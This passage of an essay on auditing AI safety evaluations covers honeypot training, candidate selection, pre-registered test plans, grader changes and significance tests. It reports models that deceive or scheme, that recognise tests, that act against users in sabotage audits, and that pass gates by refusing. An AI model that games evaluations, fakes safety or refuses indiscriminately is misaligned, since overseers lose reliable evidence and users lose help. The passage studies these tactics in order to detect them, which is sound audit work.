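Anthropic trained two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts on the honeypot suite.

Anthropic does not mention the test-like training where it reports that result. Seventeen pages later, in a list of datasets for a study of the model's internal workings, it says that one set of synthetic honeypots comes from a distribution "very similar" to one it used in training. Those are not the same prompts as the 52,000, so a reader would have had to guess that the training scenarios also resembled the main suite. Kutasov and colleagues stated the connection explicitly about seven months later. A disclosure like this belongs beside the score it affects, though I would not call this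 concealment, since the company published both facts itself.

Sonnet 4.5's good result reflected some real improvement as well as memorisation, though. In the same card, Anthropic reports large improvements on all of the automated auditor's measures of harmful autonomous action, including deception of users and attempts to undermine the company. The production model had plenty of other safety training, which the experimental models lacked. But Kutasov and colleagues say that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. The honeypot score therefore overstated how much Sonnet 4.5 had improved.

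According to Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have scored perfectly on the honeypot test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because it was trained on scenarios resembling the test. Later models' scores are better evidence because Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios, although it did monitor results on this test while developing its newer methods.

### Choosing the model with the best score

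Selection can produce a pass without any training on the test. Suppose that a developer has N candidate models with the same true pass rate p and runs each one on a test of n items. Candidate i scores

Xᵢ = p + σεᵢ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here εᵢ is luck, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation in the score. The developer keeps the highest score, and since p and σ are the same for every candidate, the expected value of that score is

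E[max Xᵢ] = p + σ·m(N).

The term m(N) is the expected largest of N independent draws of luck. If luck follows the normal curve, with density φ and cumulative probability Φ, then

m(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

The expression inside the integral covers every way for the largest draw to equal x: one of the N candidates draws x, and the other N − 1 all draw less. The result is 0 for one candidate, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few extra candidates add the most. (A dispute over Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, involved 27 private variants from one developer.)

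For example, the invented gate on unauthorised actions has 400 items and a pass mark of 95%. If 27 candidates each had a true pass rate of 94%, all of them ought to fail. But the standard error is 1.19 points, so the best score should be about 94 + 2.0 × 1.19, or 96.4%. Counting whole items instead of using the normal curve gives a slightly lower answer of 385 passes, or 96.2%. The new model in the invented suite passed 384, which is about what a developer could expect from the best of 27 models that are all below standard.

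| True pass rate of every candidate (invented) | Chance that one candidate passes the gate | Chance that at least one of 27 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 93% | 6.6% | 84% |
| 94% | 23% | over 99.9% |

Selection is likely to produce a pass only if the candidates are already close to the pass mark. If all 27 were only as good as the old model, at 91%, the developer would have about a one in twenty chance of finding one that passes. Luck of this kind would therefore rarely explain the whole rise from 91% to 96%, but it could easily explain the last two points, which decide the release.

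These figures exaggerate the effect because they assume that the candidates' chance deviations are independent. Candidates that share most of their training will tend to fail the same items. If the correlation between their chance deviations is ρ, the expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 27 candidates at 94% would still score about 95.7% and pass. At 0.8, it would score about 95.1% and barely pass.

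They also assume that no candidate is really better than another. If the candidates do differ, picking the top scorer selects for ability as well as luck. Suppose true pass rates vary around 94% with a standard deviation of one point. The top scorer of 27 would then score about 97.1% and have a true pass rate of about 95.3%, so roughly two-fifths of its lead over the average candidate would be real. The developer could reasonably choose that model but shouldn't report 97.1% as its pass rate. They should test it again on fresh items and report the second result. Rerunning the same 400 items would remove the luck of that particular run but keep any lucky match between the model and the items.

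At a capability gate, the developer would pick the lowest score instead, and the lowest of 27 equal candidates should fall about two standard errors below their true level. Anthropic used a good safeguard against this for Sonnet 4.5. It tested several snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training), including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its capability assessment then counted every score that any snapshot had reached. Luck still affects the result, but it makes the model look more dangerous.

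An auditor may find it hard to learn what N was, because a developer can submit one finished model after using gate scores to make many choices, such as which dataset to use or when to stop training. Anthropic ran many of its safety evaluations throughout Sonnet 4.5's training so that it could intervene before the final snapshot. This is good practice because it catches faults early, but each intervention that follows a gate score is also a small act of selection. Kutasov and colleagues likewise describe trying many variants of their datasets. Luck could not have produced a drop from 22% to 1%, but it could change the ranking of two datasets whose scores differ by a point.

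### Passing by refusing

A model can also pass many safety tests by refusing requests or never starting tasks, since it then cannot give harmful instructions or exceed its authority. Whether this raises its average score depends on how many components penalize refusals.

In the invented suite, only the component on benign requests is certain to penalize indiscriminate refusal. Suppose that someone trains the old model to refuse four out of every nine prompts at random, and that the truthfulness grader passes refusals because they contain nothing false. The model started with 36 failures on the gate, and refusing removes 16 of them, so it now passes 380 items, exactly the number required. Its score for answering benign requests falls from 90% to 50%, and the aggregate drops from 89 to 85, which would warn most readers. Without the benign component, the average of the other four would have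 risen from 88.75 to 93.75, and the model would have looked much safer.

A model can pass the gate by refusing at random, but one that has learned to refuse anything involving payments or passwords could pass with far fewer refusals. Its score on the benign component might hardly change, because that component contains harmless questions that look harmful but no authorised purchases. Each behaviour gate therefore needs its own matching set. For unauthorised actions, the set would contain similar tasks that the user has authorised and the model should carry out.

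Anthropic published figures of this kind side by side for Sonnet 4.5. The model responded harmlessly to 99.29% of requests that broke the company's usage policy, up from 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4, and it refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, down from 0.15%. The fall in refusals was within the margin of error, and Anthropic says that both tests are close to saturation. Still, a general habit of refusing cannot explain the gain in harmless responses, because it would have raised the refusal rate on harmless requests.

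xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has no matching figure. The violation rate on several thousand harmful prompts was 0.00, and it was 0.02 or lower when users tried a jailbreak. xAI says that it trained the model on benign requests as well as harmful ones in order to avoid needless refusals, which may have worked, but a reader cannot check it. Grok did comply with 30% of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm, a test in which a model acts through tools, so it does not refuse everything. That figure says nothing about how often it refuses harmless questions in chat.

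### Telling fitting from ordinary safety training

Every developer trains against the behaviours it measures, and this is reasonable. Kutasov and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad faults, which is useful because it ties the training to the claim the developer wants to make. If a gate covers a single known jailbreak and the developer claims only that this jailbreak no longer works, training on examples of it is a repair. The invented gate is meant to support a much broader claim, that the model stays within its authority wherever people use it. If the developer trained on scenarios from the same template, even a very good score on 400 more of them cannot support that claim.

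An auditor needs to know how similar the training material is to the test, and developers rarely disclose this. xAI says that during Grok's training, a language model judged how serious any bad behaviour was, and Grok received a lower reward accordingly. Some of this happened in "targeted environments" that xAI designed to bring out the behaviour. xAI reports that in its sabotage audits, the rate at which the model acted against its user fell from 22% for Grok 4.1 to 14%, and the rate for acting against xAI fell from 12% to 4%. It does not say whether the training environments resembled the audit scenarios, so the drop could be a general improvement, a fit to the audits, or both.

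Comparing two tests of the same tendency can help detect whether a model was fitted to one of them. On a test that Anthropic devised, the single-agent form of Grok 4.20 changed its answer to suit a misleading user in 4% of cases, compared with 7% for Grok 4. On xAI's own test, which compares the model's replies to users with opposite opinions, the rate hardly changed, from 36% to 35%. An auditor would expect a difference like this if training had fitted a model to one test. It is far from proof, because the two tests measure somewhat different things and the score on Anthropic's had little room to fall.

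It is better to plan the comparison in advance, as Anthropic did when it had Claude work as an automated researcher and look for ways to correct ten alignment failures in smaller models. Claude could use the target benchmarks while it worked, but Anthropic then checked the methods on alignment tests that Claude had never seen. It also checked that the models had not lost capabilities, partly because safety training can make a model refuse too often. The best methods worked on the withheld tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Such checks matter more for automated research than for a team of people, because an agent that can work around the clock will try a great many fixes.

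Developers could also state what they did not train against. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. This makes the written reasoning more useful as evidence, because the model was not rewarded for making it look good. A developer could similarly name the scenarios, templates and graders from a release test that it kept out of training.

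Removing training can also show how much a score depended on it. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that the model got somewhat worse at resisting injected instructions and in adversarial situations, and thinks this is probably because Anthropic had removed training on them to avoid dishonesty. If he is right, the earlier scores depended on direct training, and an auditor should not assume that the skill carries over to new types of attack. The earlier scores would still not be false, because resistance to injected instructions may be a skill that a model can only learn from examples.

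Even a gain that appears on several tests may come from a model that has learned to recognise tests. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training that cut measured scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes) about thirtyfold in OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini. The models' situational awareness, which includes knowing when they are being tested, rose during the same training. The drop therefore reflects both better behaviour and better recognition of tests, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

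For the invented gate, the auditor should ask the developer for the training scenarios that involve permission or authority, the instructions used to generate them, and the number of candidates and datasets that anyone compared by gate score. Training on similar scenarios was ordinary safety work, and the pass is sound, if the model also does well on tasks by an independent author and still completes the tasks that users have authorised. If the model does well only on scenarios from the original template, the auditor should treat the gate as untested.

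## Fixing the test on record and re-scoring old results

When a developer changes a test that decides release, an auditor can best judge the result by checking it against a plan the developer wrote before anyone saw how the new model scored. If there is no plan, or the developer had a good reason to depart from it, the auditor can still score the old and new models under both versions of the test to see how much of the gain came from the new model and how much came from the change to the test.

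### What to freeze before the run

The plan has to fix every adjustable part of the test, as well as the analysis and the rule for choosing which model to submit. The table shows what such a plan might contain for the invented gate on unauthorised actions.

| Part to freeze | Entry for the invented gate |
|---|---|
| Items | The full text of 400 numbered scenarios, with every file the model can open |
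| Grader | The exact version of the grading model, its complete prompt and its settings |
| Harness | The code version, the model's instructions, its tools and a copy of the sandbox |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, time and cost per item; staff hours spent on prompting |
| Attempts | One try per item, one run of the whole test |
| Exclusions | A run is void only if the sandbox crashes before the model acts, and the team then repeats it |
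| Weights | Every item counts equally; the component has a weight of 0.2 |
| Threshold | At least 380 passes |
| Analysis | The script that turns marks into a score, and what the team will conclude if the result is uncertain |
| Choice of model | The candidate with the best score on a separate development test, chosen before the gate run |

The last row is needed because a frozen test gives little protection if the developer can test 27 candidates on it and submit the luckiest. The developer should also freeze the plan before the first gate run on any candidate, not just before the final run.

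The entries have to be specific, because one that said only "generous token limit, Python allowed" would let someone change the result later by adjusting the limits. For its set of very hard mathematics problems, the research organisation Epoch AI publishes the entire prompt and the exact limits. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can use at most 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes, and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Each piece of Python code can run for 30 seconds, with fixed versions of eight software libraries.

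A plan can also record the score the team expects. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a protocol that the evaluators register or commit to before the run. The protocol lists decision rules, permitted deviations and the expected score relative to a baseline. If the team had predicted that a particular training change would raise the score from 91 to about 96, the auditor would have a specific claim to check.

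Some evaluation software already keeps part of the plan in a single file. Red Hat, a software company, describes one for its EvalHub tool that lists the components, their weights, a threshold for each and a threshold for the weighted average. In its worked example, a model passes overall with 61.4 against a required 55, despite missing the thresholds on two components. But the weights and scores printed in the same example give

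(2 × 71.2 + 1.5 × 58.3 + 0.5 × 22.1 + 1.5 × 51.8 + 1 × 29.4 + 0.5 × 31.2) / 7 = 51.9,

which fails. The figures are only illustrative, so no real model got through by mistake, but an auditor should always recompute the total from the frozen weights. The file is also easy to edit. One command changes the overall threshold, and users have to label their runs with the file's version themselves if they want to tell old results from new ones.

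### Proving that the plan has not changed

Publishing the whole plan would expose the test items, which could then end up in training data, and some items on biology or cyberattacks are dangerous to publish at all. A cryptographic hash lets a developer commit to a plan while keeping it secret. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and a brute-force search would take around 2¹²⁸ computations.

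The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer puts the plan in a file F and generates a long random string r.
2. It computes h = SHA-256(r ‖ F), where ‖ means joining the two together.
3. Before the first gate run, it publishes h somewhere that records the date and that it cannot edit later.
4. After the run, it gives F and r to the auditor, who repeats the computation and checks that the result is h.

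The random string keeps outsiders from guessing the contents of F. If F contained only the pass threshold, they could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

The developer can also hash each item separately, with its own random string. An auditor can then check a few items without seeing the others. If the developer publishes 400 item hashes and later reports a score on 383 items, the auditor can ask for the 17 missing items and check whether the model failed most of them.

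A matching hash proves that the file existed in exactly this form when the developer published the hash. It does not prove that the developer used the file in the run, so the auditor has to check the run logs for that. It also does not prove that nobody had seen the results by then, because a team could run the gate on Monday and publish the hash on Tuesday. Finally, a matching hash does not show that the plan is a good one, since the plan may use a lenient grader.

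A dishonest developer could publish hashes of twenty different plans and reveal only the one its model passes. To prevent this, the auditor needs a complete numbered list of the hashes for each release, and the developer has to reveal the plan behind each one.

Hashing also cannot freeze anything outside the file. If the plan names a grading model that another company hosts, that company can update the model while the name stays the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among its threats to replication, because the model's outputs change and researchers can no longer access the original version. A developer that holds the grader's weights can hash those too. Otherwise, it can keep a few hundred graded answers and regrade them before each use of the grader, which will reveal a change but not undo it.

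### Comparing the plan with the report

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for longer. Laws in many places, including the United States, require them to register a clinical trial and name the outcomes they will measure before it starts. Some then report different outcomes, which is called outcome switching. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, explains that they may drop a registered main outcome, add a new one, swap a main outcome with a secondary one, or change when they measure it. A developer would do something similar if it planned to use a component as a gate but later reported it only for information.

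*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked for outcome switching in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, the last registry entry from before that date. The researcher listed every planned outcome, searched the published report for each one, and listed any reported outcomes that were not in the plan. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it in full. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

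Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction. The trial reports correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without disclosing the additions. All five journals officially endorsed the reporting guidelines that these trials broke. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

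COMPare counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors declared the change, because there are often good reasons for one. The team followed the same rule, declaring two measures it had added that were not in its own protocol. It did not judge the researchers' motives. An AI auditor could sensibly do the same, since an auditor can establish that an undeclared change took place before anyone knows the reason for it.

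For each of the ten entries in the freeze list, the auditor would record one of four findings: unchanged, changed and declared, changed without a declaration, or impossible to tell. The fourth finding is likely to be common. COMPare found a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials it checked and had to rely on registry entries for the rest. AI developers don't have to use any equivalent registry, so an auditor may find nothing to compare the report with.

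### What reporting standards cover

The closest AI counterpart to the medical guidelines is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capability. Most of its 28 criteria have a minimum and a fuller standard. A developer that uses an automated grader has to name the underlying model, describe any changes to it and say whether anyone compared its marks with human experts' marks. The fuller standard for elicitation includes the tools, prompts, token limits and sampling settings. Other criteria cover the number of items, the number of runs and the exact model version.

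One criterion that is especially useful for a gate requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example in which a developer sends the British and American government testing bodies a list of five conditions and agrees to raise the model's risk level if the model meets any three. The developer may change its mind later if it acknowledges the change.

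STREAM's checklist covers most of the freeze list, but it has no entry for how the developer chose the final model from its candidates. STREAM is also a reporting standard, and McCaslin and colleagues say it does not assess the quality of the tests, so a developer could score well by fully disclosing a weak test.

Before the STREAM standard existed, few developers reported what would have changed their minds. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports stated concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions, and none fully described its elicitation. They were among the most detailed reports of the time, but they are now well over a year old, so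 they are a baseline for judging newer reports rather than evidence of current practice.

Other standards are newer and less settled. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests of language models, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a checklist for studies of off-the-shelf models. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, applies to many tests of agents (models that act through tools over many steps) but leaves the design of their harnesses and sandboxes to other guides. An auditor of the invented gate, where the model acts through tools, would therefore need more than one of these documents.

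### Scoring both models under both tests

Even a well-documented plan may need to change. If the team discovers after the run that its grader fails good answers, it shouldn't keep the faulty marks just because the plan required them. It can correct the grader and report both the original and corrected results. Cross-scoring then separates the effect of the correction from the effect of the new model.

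Suppose that in the invented suite the developer replaced both the model and the grader between the two rounds of testing, and nothing else. The published scores, 91 and 96, compare the old model under the old grader with the new model under the new grader. The auditor fills in the two missing combinations as follows:

1. Collect the saved answers of both models to all 400 items, along with both versions of the grader.
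2. Run the old grader on the old model's answers again. It should give 364 passes, as it did originally. If it doesn't, the grader has changed or gives inconsistent marks, and the auditor has to sort that out first.
3. Run the new grader on the old model's answers and the old grader on the new model's answers.
4. Put all four scores in one table and compare them along the rows and columns.

| Invented gate scores (passes out of 400) | Old grader | New grader | Effect of the grader |
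|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 91 (364) | 95 (380) | +4 |
| New model | 92 (368) | 96 (384) | +4 |
| **Effect of the model** | **+1** | **+1** | |

Write S(model, grader) for a score. The published gain splits into two parts:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(old, new) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] = 4 + 1.

Four of the five points come from the change of grader and one from the change of model. The old model would have passed the gate under the new grader, and the new model would have failed under the old grader. The remaining point is a difference of four items, which could be due to luck or to training on similar scenarios. Cross-scoring cannot detect such training because all four scores use the same items.

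The published aggregate stayed at 89.0, but under the new grader the old model would have scored 95 on the gate and 89.8 in aggregate. The new model is therefore 0.8 points worse overall when both are scored with the same grader.

### When the two effects do not add up

In that example, the new grader adds four points whichever model it marks. Often the effect of a new test depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. It can be measured by subtracting one grader effect from the other:

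I = [S(new, new) − S(new, old)] − [S(old, new) − S(old, old)].

For the invented gate, the interaction is I = 4 − 4 = 0. Suppose instead that the old model scores 91 under both graders, while the new model scores 91 under the old grader and 96 under the new one. The interaction is then five points, which is the entire gain. Crediting half of the gain to the model and half to the grader would be misleading, because neither change alone moved the score.

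A result like this may mean that the new model has learned a better way of declining an unauthorised task, which the old grader was too crude to detect. Or the model may behave no better but have learned a style of answer that the new grader scores more highly. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and give them higher marks, which would also produce an interaction. The auditor has to read the answers to tell these explanations apart.

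Reed and colleagues give a real example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's report on o3, models had to pick a single correct option, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. The test's designers at SecureBio recommended a harder format, in which a model must identify every correct option.

| Virology Capabilities Test | Single correct option | All correct options |
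|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |
| **Difference** | **0 points** | **9 points** |

Someone who saw only the results from the easier format would conclude that the new model was no more capable than the old one. Reed and colleagues suggest that the format may have reached its ceiling and could no longer distinguish the two models. The comparison is imperfect because different organisations ran the tests and OpenAI used an early version with slightly different questions. SecureBio also published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. Still, a developer could hide a real gain at a capability gate by switching to an easy format on which both models have already reached the ceiling.

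### Why agent tasks need new runs

Re-grading works when the model finishes its answer before the grader sees it. In the invented gate, the model takes many steps, and each depends on what its tools returned in the previous step. Changing the tools, the instructions or the token limit can therefore change everything the model does afterwards.

In OpenAI's office tasks, for example, if the old model ran without the written policy on when to stop and ask, its saved transcripts cannot show how it would have behaved with the policy. The only way to get the missing score is to run the old model again with the policy.

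Saved runs are enough to re-score old results if only the grader changed, the model received no feedback from the grader during the task, and the developer kept everything the grader examines. For an agent, this includes the final state of files and accounts as well as the transcript, because a model may write that it cancelled a payment that went through.

If the developer changed both the harness and the grader, the auditor needs four sets of runs, one for each model in each harness. Marking each set with both graders gives eight scores. The auditor should do all the runs over the same period, because an outside website or service may have changed since the original test. The auditor should also repeat the runs to average out luck. METR, for instance, typically runs each model eight times on each task when it measures time horizons.

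Cross-scoring requires access to the old model. A developer that has deleted the model, or altered it without keeping a copy, cannot cross-score even if every record of the original test survives. Freezing the test therefore includes keeping the last released model and its harness in working order.

### Using people to check the new grader

Cross-scoring shows that the new grader is more lenient, but the new grader may also be more accurate. The auditor can check its accuracy by asking people to mark the same answers.

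Suppose the new grader changed 18 of the new model's marks, with 17 going from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. The two graders agreed on another 367 passes and 15 failures. At least two qualified people should mark each of the 18 disputed answers, without knowing which model wrote it or what either grader decided. They should judge whether the model acted without authority, since that is what the gate is meant to test. If they used the new grader's instructions, they might repeat its mistakes.

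We assume for now that the graders were right wherever they agreed, and that the one new failure was also graded correctly. The new model then has 367 passes plus however many of the 17 upgrades the human raters accept. It needs 380, so they must accept at least 13.

| Upgrades that raters accept, out of 17 (invented) | New model's passes | Gate result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 382 | Pass |
| 13 | 380 | Just passes |
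| 5 | 372 | Fail |

If the raters accept 15, the change was mostly a proper correction and the new model deserves its pass, even though it is only slightly better than the old one. If they accept five, the developer has made the test easier.

Checking only the disputed answers misses mistakes that both graders made. A small random sample of the 367 agreed passes isn't enough to rule these out when the margin is this thin. If people check 100 of them and find no errors, an error rate of up to about 3%, or 11 wrong passes, is still plausible, and a model with 382 passes can lose only two and still meet the threshold. For a close result, people should mark all 400 answers. At eight minutes each, this would take each rater about 53 hours, which is reasonable for a decision about releasing a frontier model.

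Human raters can disagree too. The auditor should report how often they disagree, and what the gate result would be if every disputed case were scored against the model.

### Two corrections made in public

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation of time horizons. METR (2026) explains that its statistical model estimates the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

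where h is the time horizon (the length at which p is one half) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software should have chosen the values of h and β that best fitted the results. But it also subtracted a penalty of β², which favoured small values of β and made every curve a little too flat. METR made the penalty negligible by increasing the weight on the data from 10 to 100,000.

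The correction reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier language models, so METR could not have corrected the old scores by applying one percentage to all of them. It had to refit the curve for each model, but it did not have to run any of the models again.

The penalty had also tended to lower the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. Removing it therefore moved the two measures in opposite directions for the strongest models. If a developer's capability gate used time horizons, the same correction could make the model look less dangerous on one measure and more dangerous on the other, so the plan has to name the measure in advance.

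METR also shows how much the estimate can still vary with choices about the analysis after the mistake is fixed. Its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes with only the private ones. In another check, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the new curve was steeper. METR considers several of the alternatives reasonable, and most stay within its very wide margins of error. A developer who chose among them after seeing the results could put the model on either side of a ten-hour limit.

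METR is similarly open about changes to its tasks. In January it expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, as METR (2026) reported at the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents the old and new versions separately and links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

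In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores once people had checked the problems. On 12 June it released a corrected set, with 135 of the original 350 problems repaired and 12 removed, or 42% in total. It published the counts for each difficulty level and kept the old version available.

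*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while rankings stayed broadly similar. At first, Epoch recalculated scores for only some notable models. A new model's score on the corrected set can't be compared fairly with an older model's score on the original, so the older models Epoch left out have no score usable as a baseline.

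A correction that leaves the ranking of models unchanged doesn't affect which one is best, but it can change which models pass a gate with a fixed pass mark. If every model gains ten points, for example, several may cross the mark. A developer that makes a correction this large has to decide whether the old pass mark still makes sense, and should do so before looking at which models would pass.

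## Statistical tests on component scores

Even if an auditor scores two models with the same items, grader and harness, their gate scores can differ by chance. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The result depends on whether the models answered the same items, how many components the auditor examined, and whether the items are independent. The calculations below use the scores of the invented suite.

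### Testing each component

Suppose that each model answered its own random sample of 400 items. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of items per model, the test statistic is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n).

The denominator is the standard error of the difference, so z is the change measured in standard errors. The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large, in either direction, if the models' true pass rates were equal. For the gate, p̄ is 0.935 and the standard error is 1.74 points, so z is 5/1.74, or 2.87.

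| Component (invented figures) | Change in points | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −1 | 1.97 | −0.51 | 0.61 |
| Answering benign requests | −2 | 2.21 | −0.90 | 0.37 |
| Truthfulness | −1 | 2.62 | −0.38 | 0.70 |
| Resisting injected instructions | −1 | 2.34 | −0.43 | 0.67 |
| Avoiding unauthorised actions (gate) | +5 | 1.74 | 2.87 | 0.004 |

Only the gate score changed by more than chance would usually produce. The four-item fall in refusals of harmful requests needs no explanation beyond chance, which would produce a change of that size more than half the time. The fall had looked odd because the model seemed to have become more cautious.

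An auditor who tests five components has five chances of finding a large change by accident. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises the gate's p-value from 0.004 to 0.02, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a suite of twenty components, the corrected p-value would be 0.08, and the same five-point rise would not be significant.

### When both models answered the same items

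Developers normally give both models the same items, and treating the results as separate samples then wastes information. Some items are hard for every model and others are easy, and that variation cancels out when an auditor compares the two models item by item. Suppose that the item records for the gate look like this:

| Gate items (invented figures) | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
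| **Old model passes** | 358 | 6 |
| **Old model fails** | 26 | 10 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 368 items on which the models agree. If the models were equally good, each of the other 32 items would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. With b newly passed items and c newly failed ones,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (26 − 6) / √32 = 3.54.

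An exact binomial test gives a probability of about 0.0005 for a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6 in 32 fair coin tosses, or about 0.003 after correction for five components.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of this test to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has degraded it. They calculate that for two models that each pass about half the items and disagree on a tenth of them, the separate-samples method overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. The factor for the invented gate is only 1.23 because both models pass nearly every item, which leaves less variation to cancel.

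They also measured how often results change when nothing of substance has. Running the same model again, or on different hardware or software, changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks on about 25,000 items. At those rates, 5 to 11 of the gate's 400 marks would change, in roughly equal numbers in each direction. The invented gate has 32 changes, well above that range, and most are in one direction.

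The auditor needs records that link each item to both models' results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, kept the result of every item but did not link items across conditions, so it could not use McNemar's test.

If a developer publishes only the totals, an auditor can still work out the range of possible z values. The old model failed 36 items, so the new one can have newly passed at most 36, in which case it newly failed 16 and z is 2.77. If it newly passed 20 and newly failed none, z is 4.47. The gate's rise is therefore significant on its own whatever the item records contain, provided that both models took the same items and the items are independent.

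### Testing all five components at once

An auditor with no particular component in mind might prefer a single test of whether anything changed. If the components use different items, the auditor can square the five z values and add them:

χ² = 0.51² + 0.90² + 0.38² + 0.43² + 2.87² ≈ 9.6.

If no component has really changed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, one per component. The p-value is about 0.09, so the joint test does not detect the change in the gate.

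The gate contributes 8.2 of the 9.6. The sum must exceed 11.07 to be significant at the 5% level with five components, but only 3.84 with one. The four components that barely changed add only 1.4 to the sum but raise the threshold by more than seven. With linked item records, the gate alone contributes 12.5, so the joint test's p-value is at most 0.03.

Naming the gate in advance avoids both the higher threshold and the Bonferroni correction. The developer's release rules usually name it already. If a rule dated before the test run makes unauthorised actions the only gate, the auditor can test that component alone and use the uncorrected p-value. If the rules name three gates, the auditor corrects for three tests, regardless of how many other components are in the suite. An auditor who identifies the gate only after seeing that its score changed most has to correct for all five components.

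Kübler and colleagues compare several ways of combining tests. Their pooled test puts the items from every component together, and it works best when a fault affects all the components. It cannot detect the change in the invented suite, because the total number of passes is the same. Their "max drop" test takes the largest standardised fall in any component and simulates how large the largest fall would be by chance. In their simulations, it was the best test for finding a fault in a single component. For one compressed version of the model Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the max drop test gave 0.014. But they tested ten variants of that model, so one result of that size could still be due to chance.

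New items provide a better check on a component chosen after seeing the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small models on subtly harmful medical advice and measured whether their behaviour changed in other areas. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions, the overall score did not move, but two dimensions seemed to. He wrote new questions for those two and tested again. On one of them, which measures whether a model declines to seek unneeded resources or power, the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of several noisy results is usually large partly by chance.

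A more direct test for targeted retuning compares the gate's change with the change in the rest of the suite. The other four components fell by an average of 1.25 points, so the gate rose by 6.25 points relative to them, with a standard error of 2.09 points (z ≈ 3.0). A general improvement in the model would raise many scores together and produce a smaller difference.

The number of tests also includes any that the developer ran. If the developer compared 27 candidate models with the old one on all five components and submitted the most impressive result, it made 135 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for that many raises even the paired p-value of 0.0005 to about 0.07. This correction is too strict when the candidates share most of their training, but an auditor who doesn't know the number of candidates can't work out by how much.

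### Why the aggregate barely registers the change

The aggregate is the average of five components, so its standard error is one-fifth of the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

(1/5) × √(1.97² + 2.21² + 2.62² + 2.34² + 1.74²) ≈ 0.98 points.

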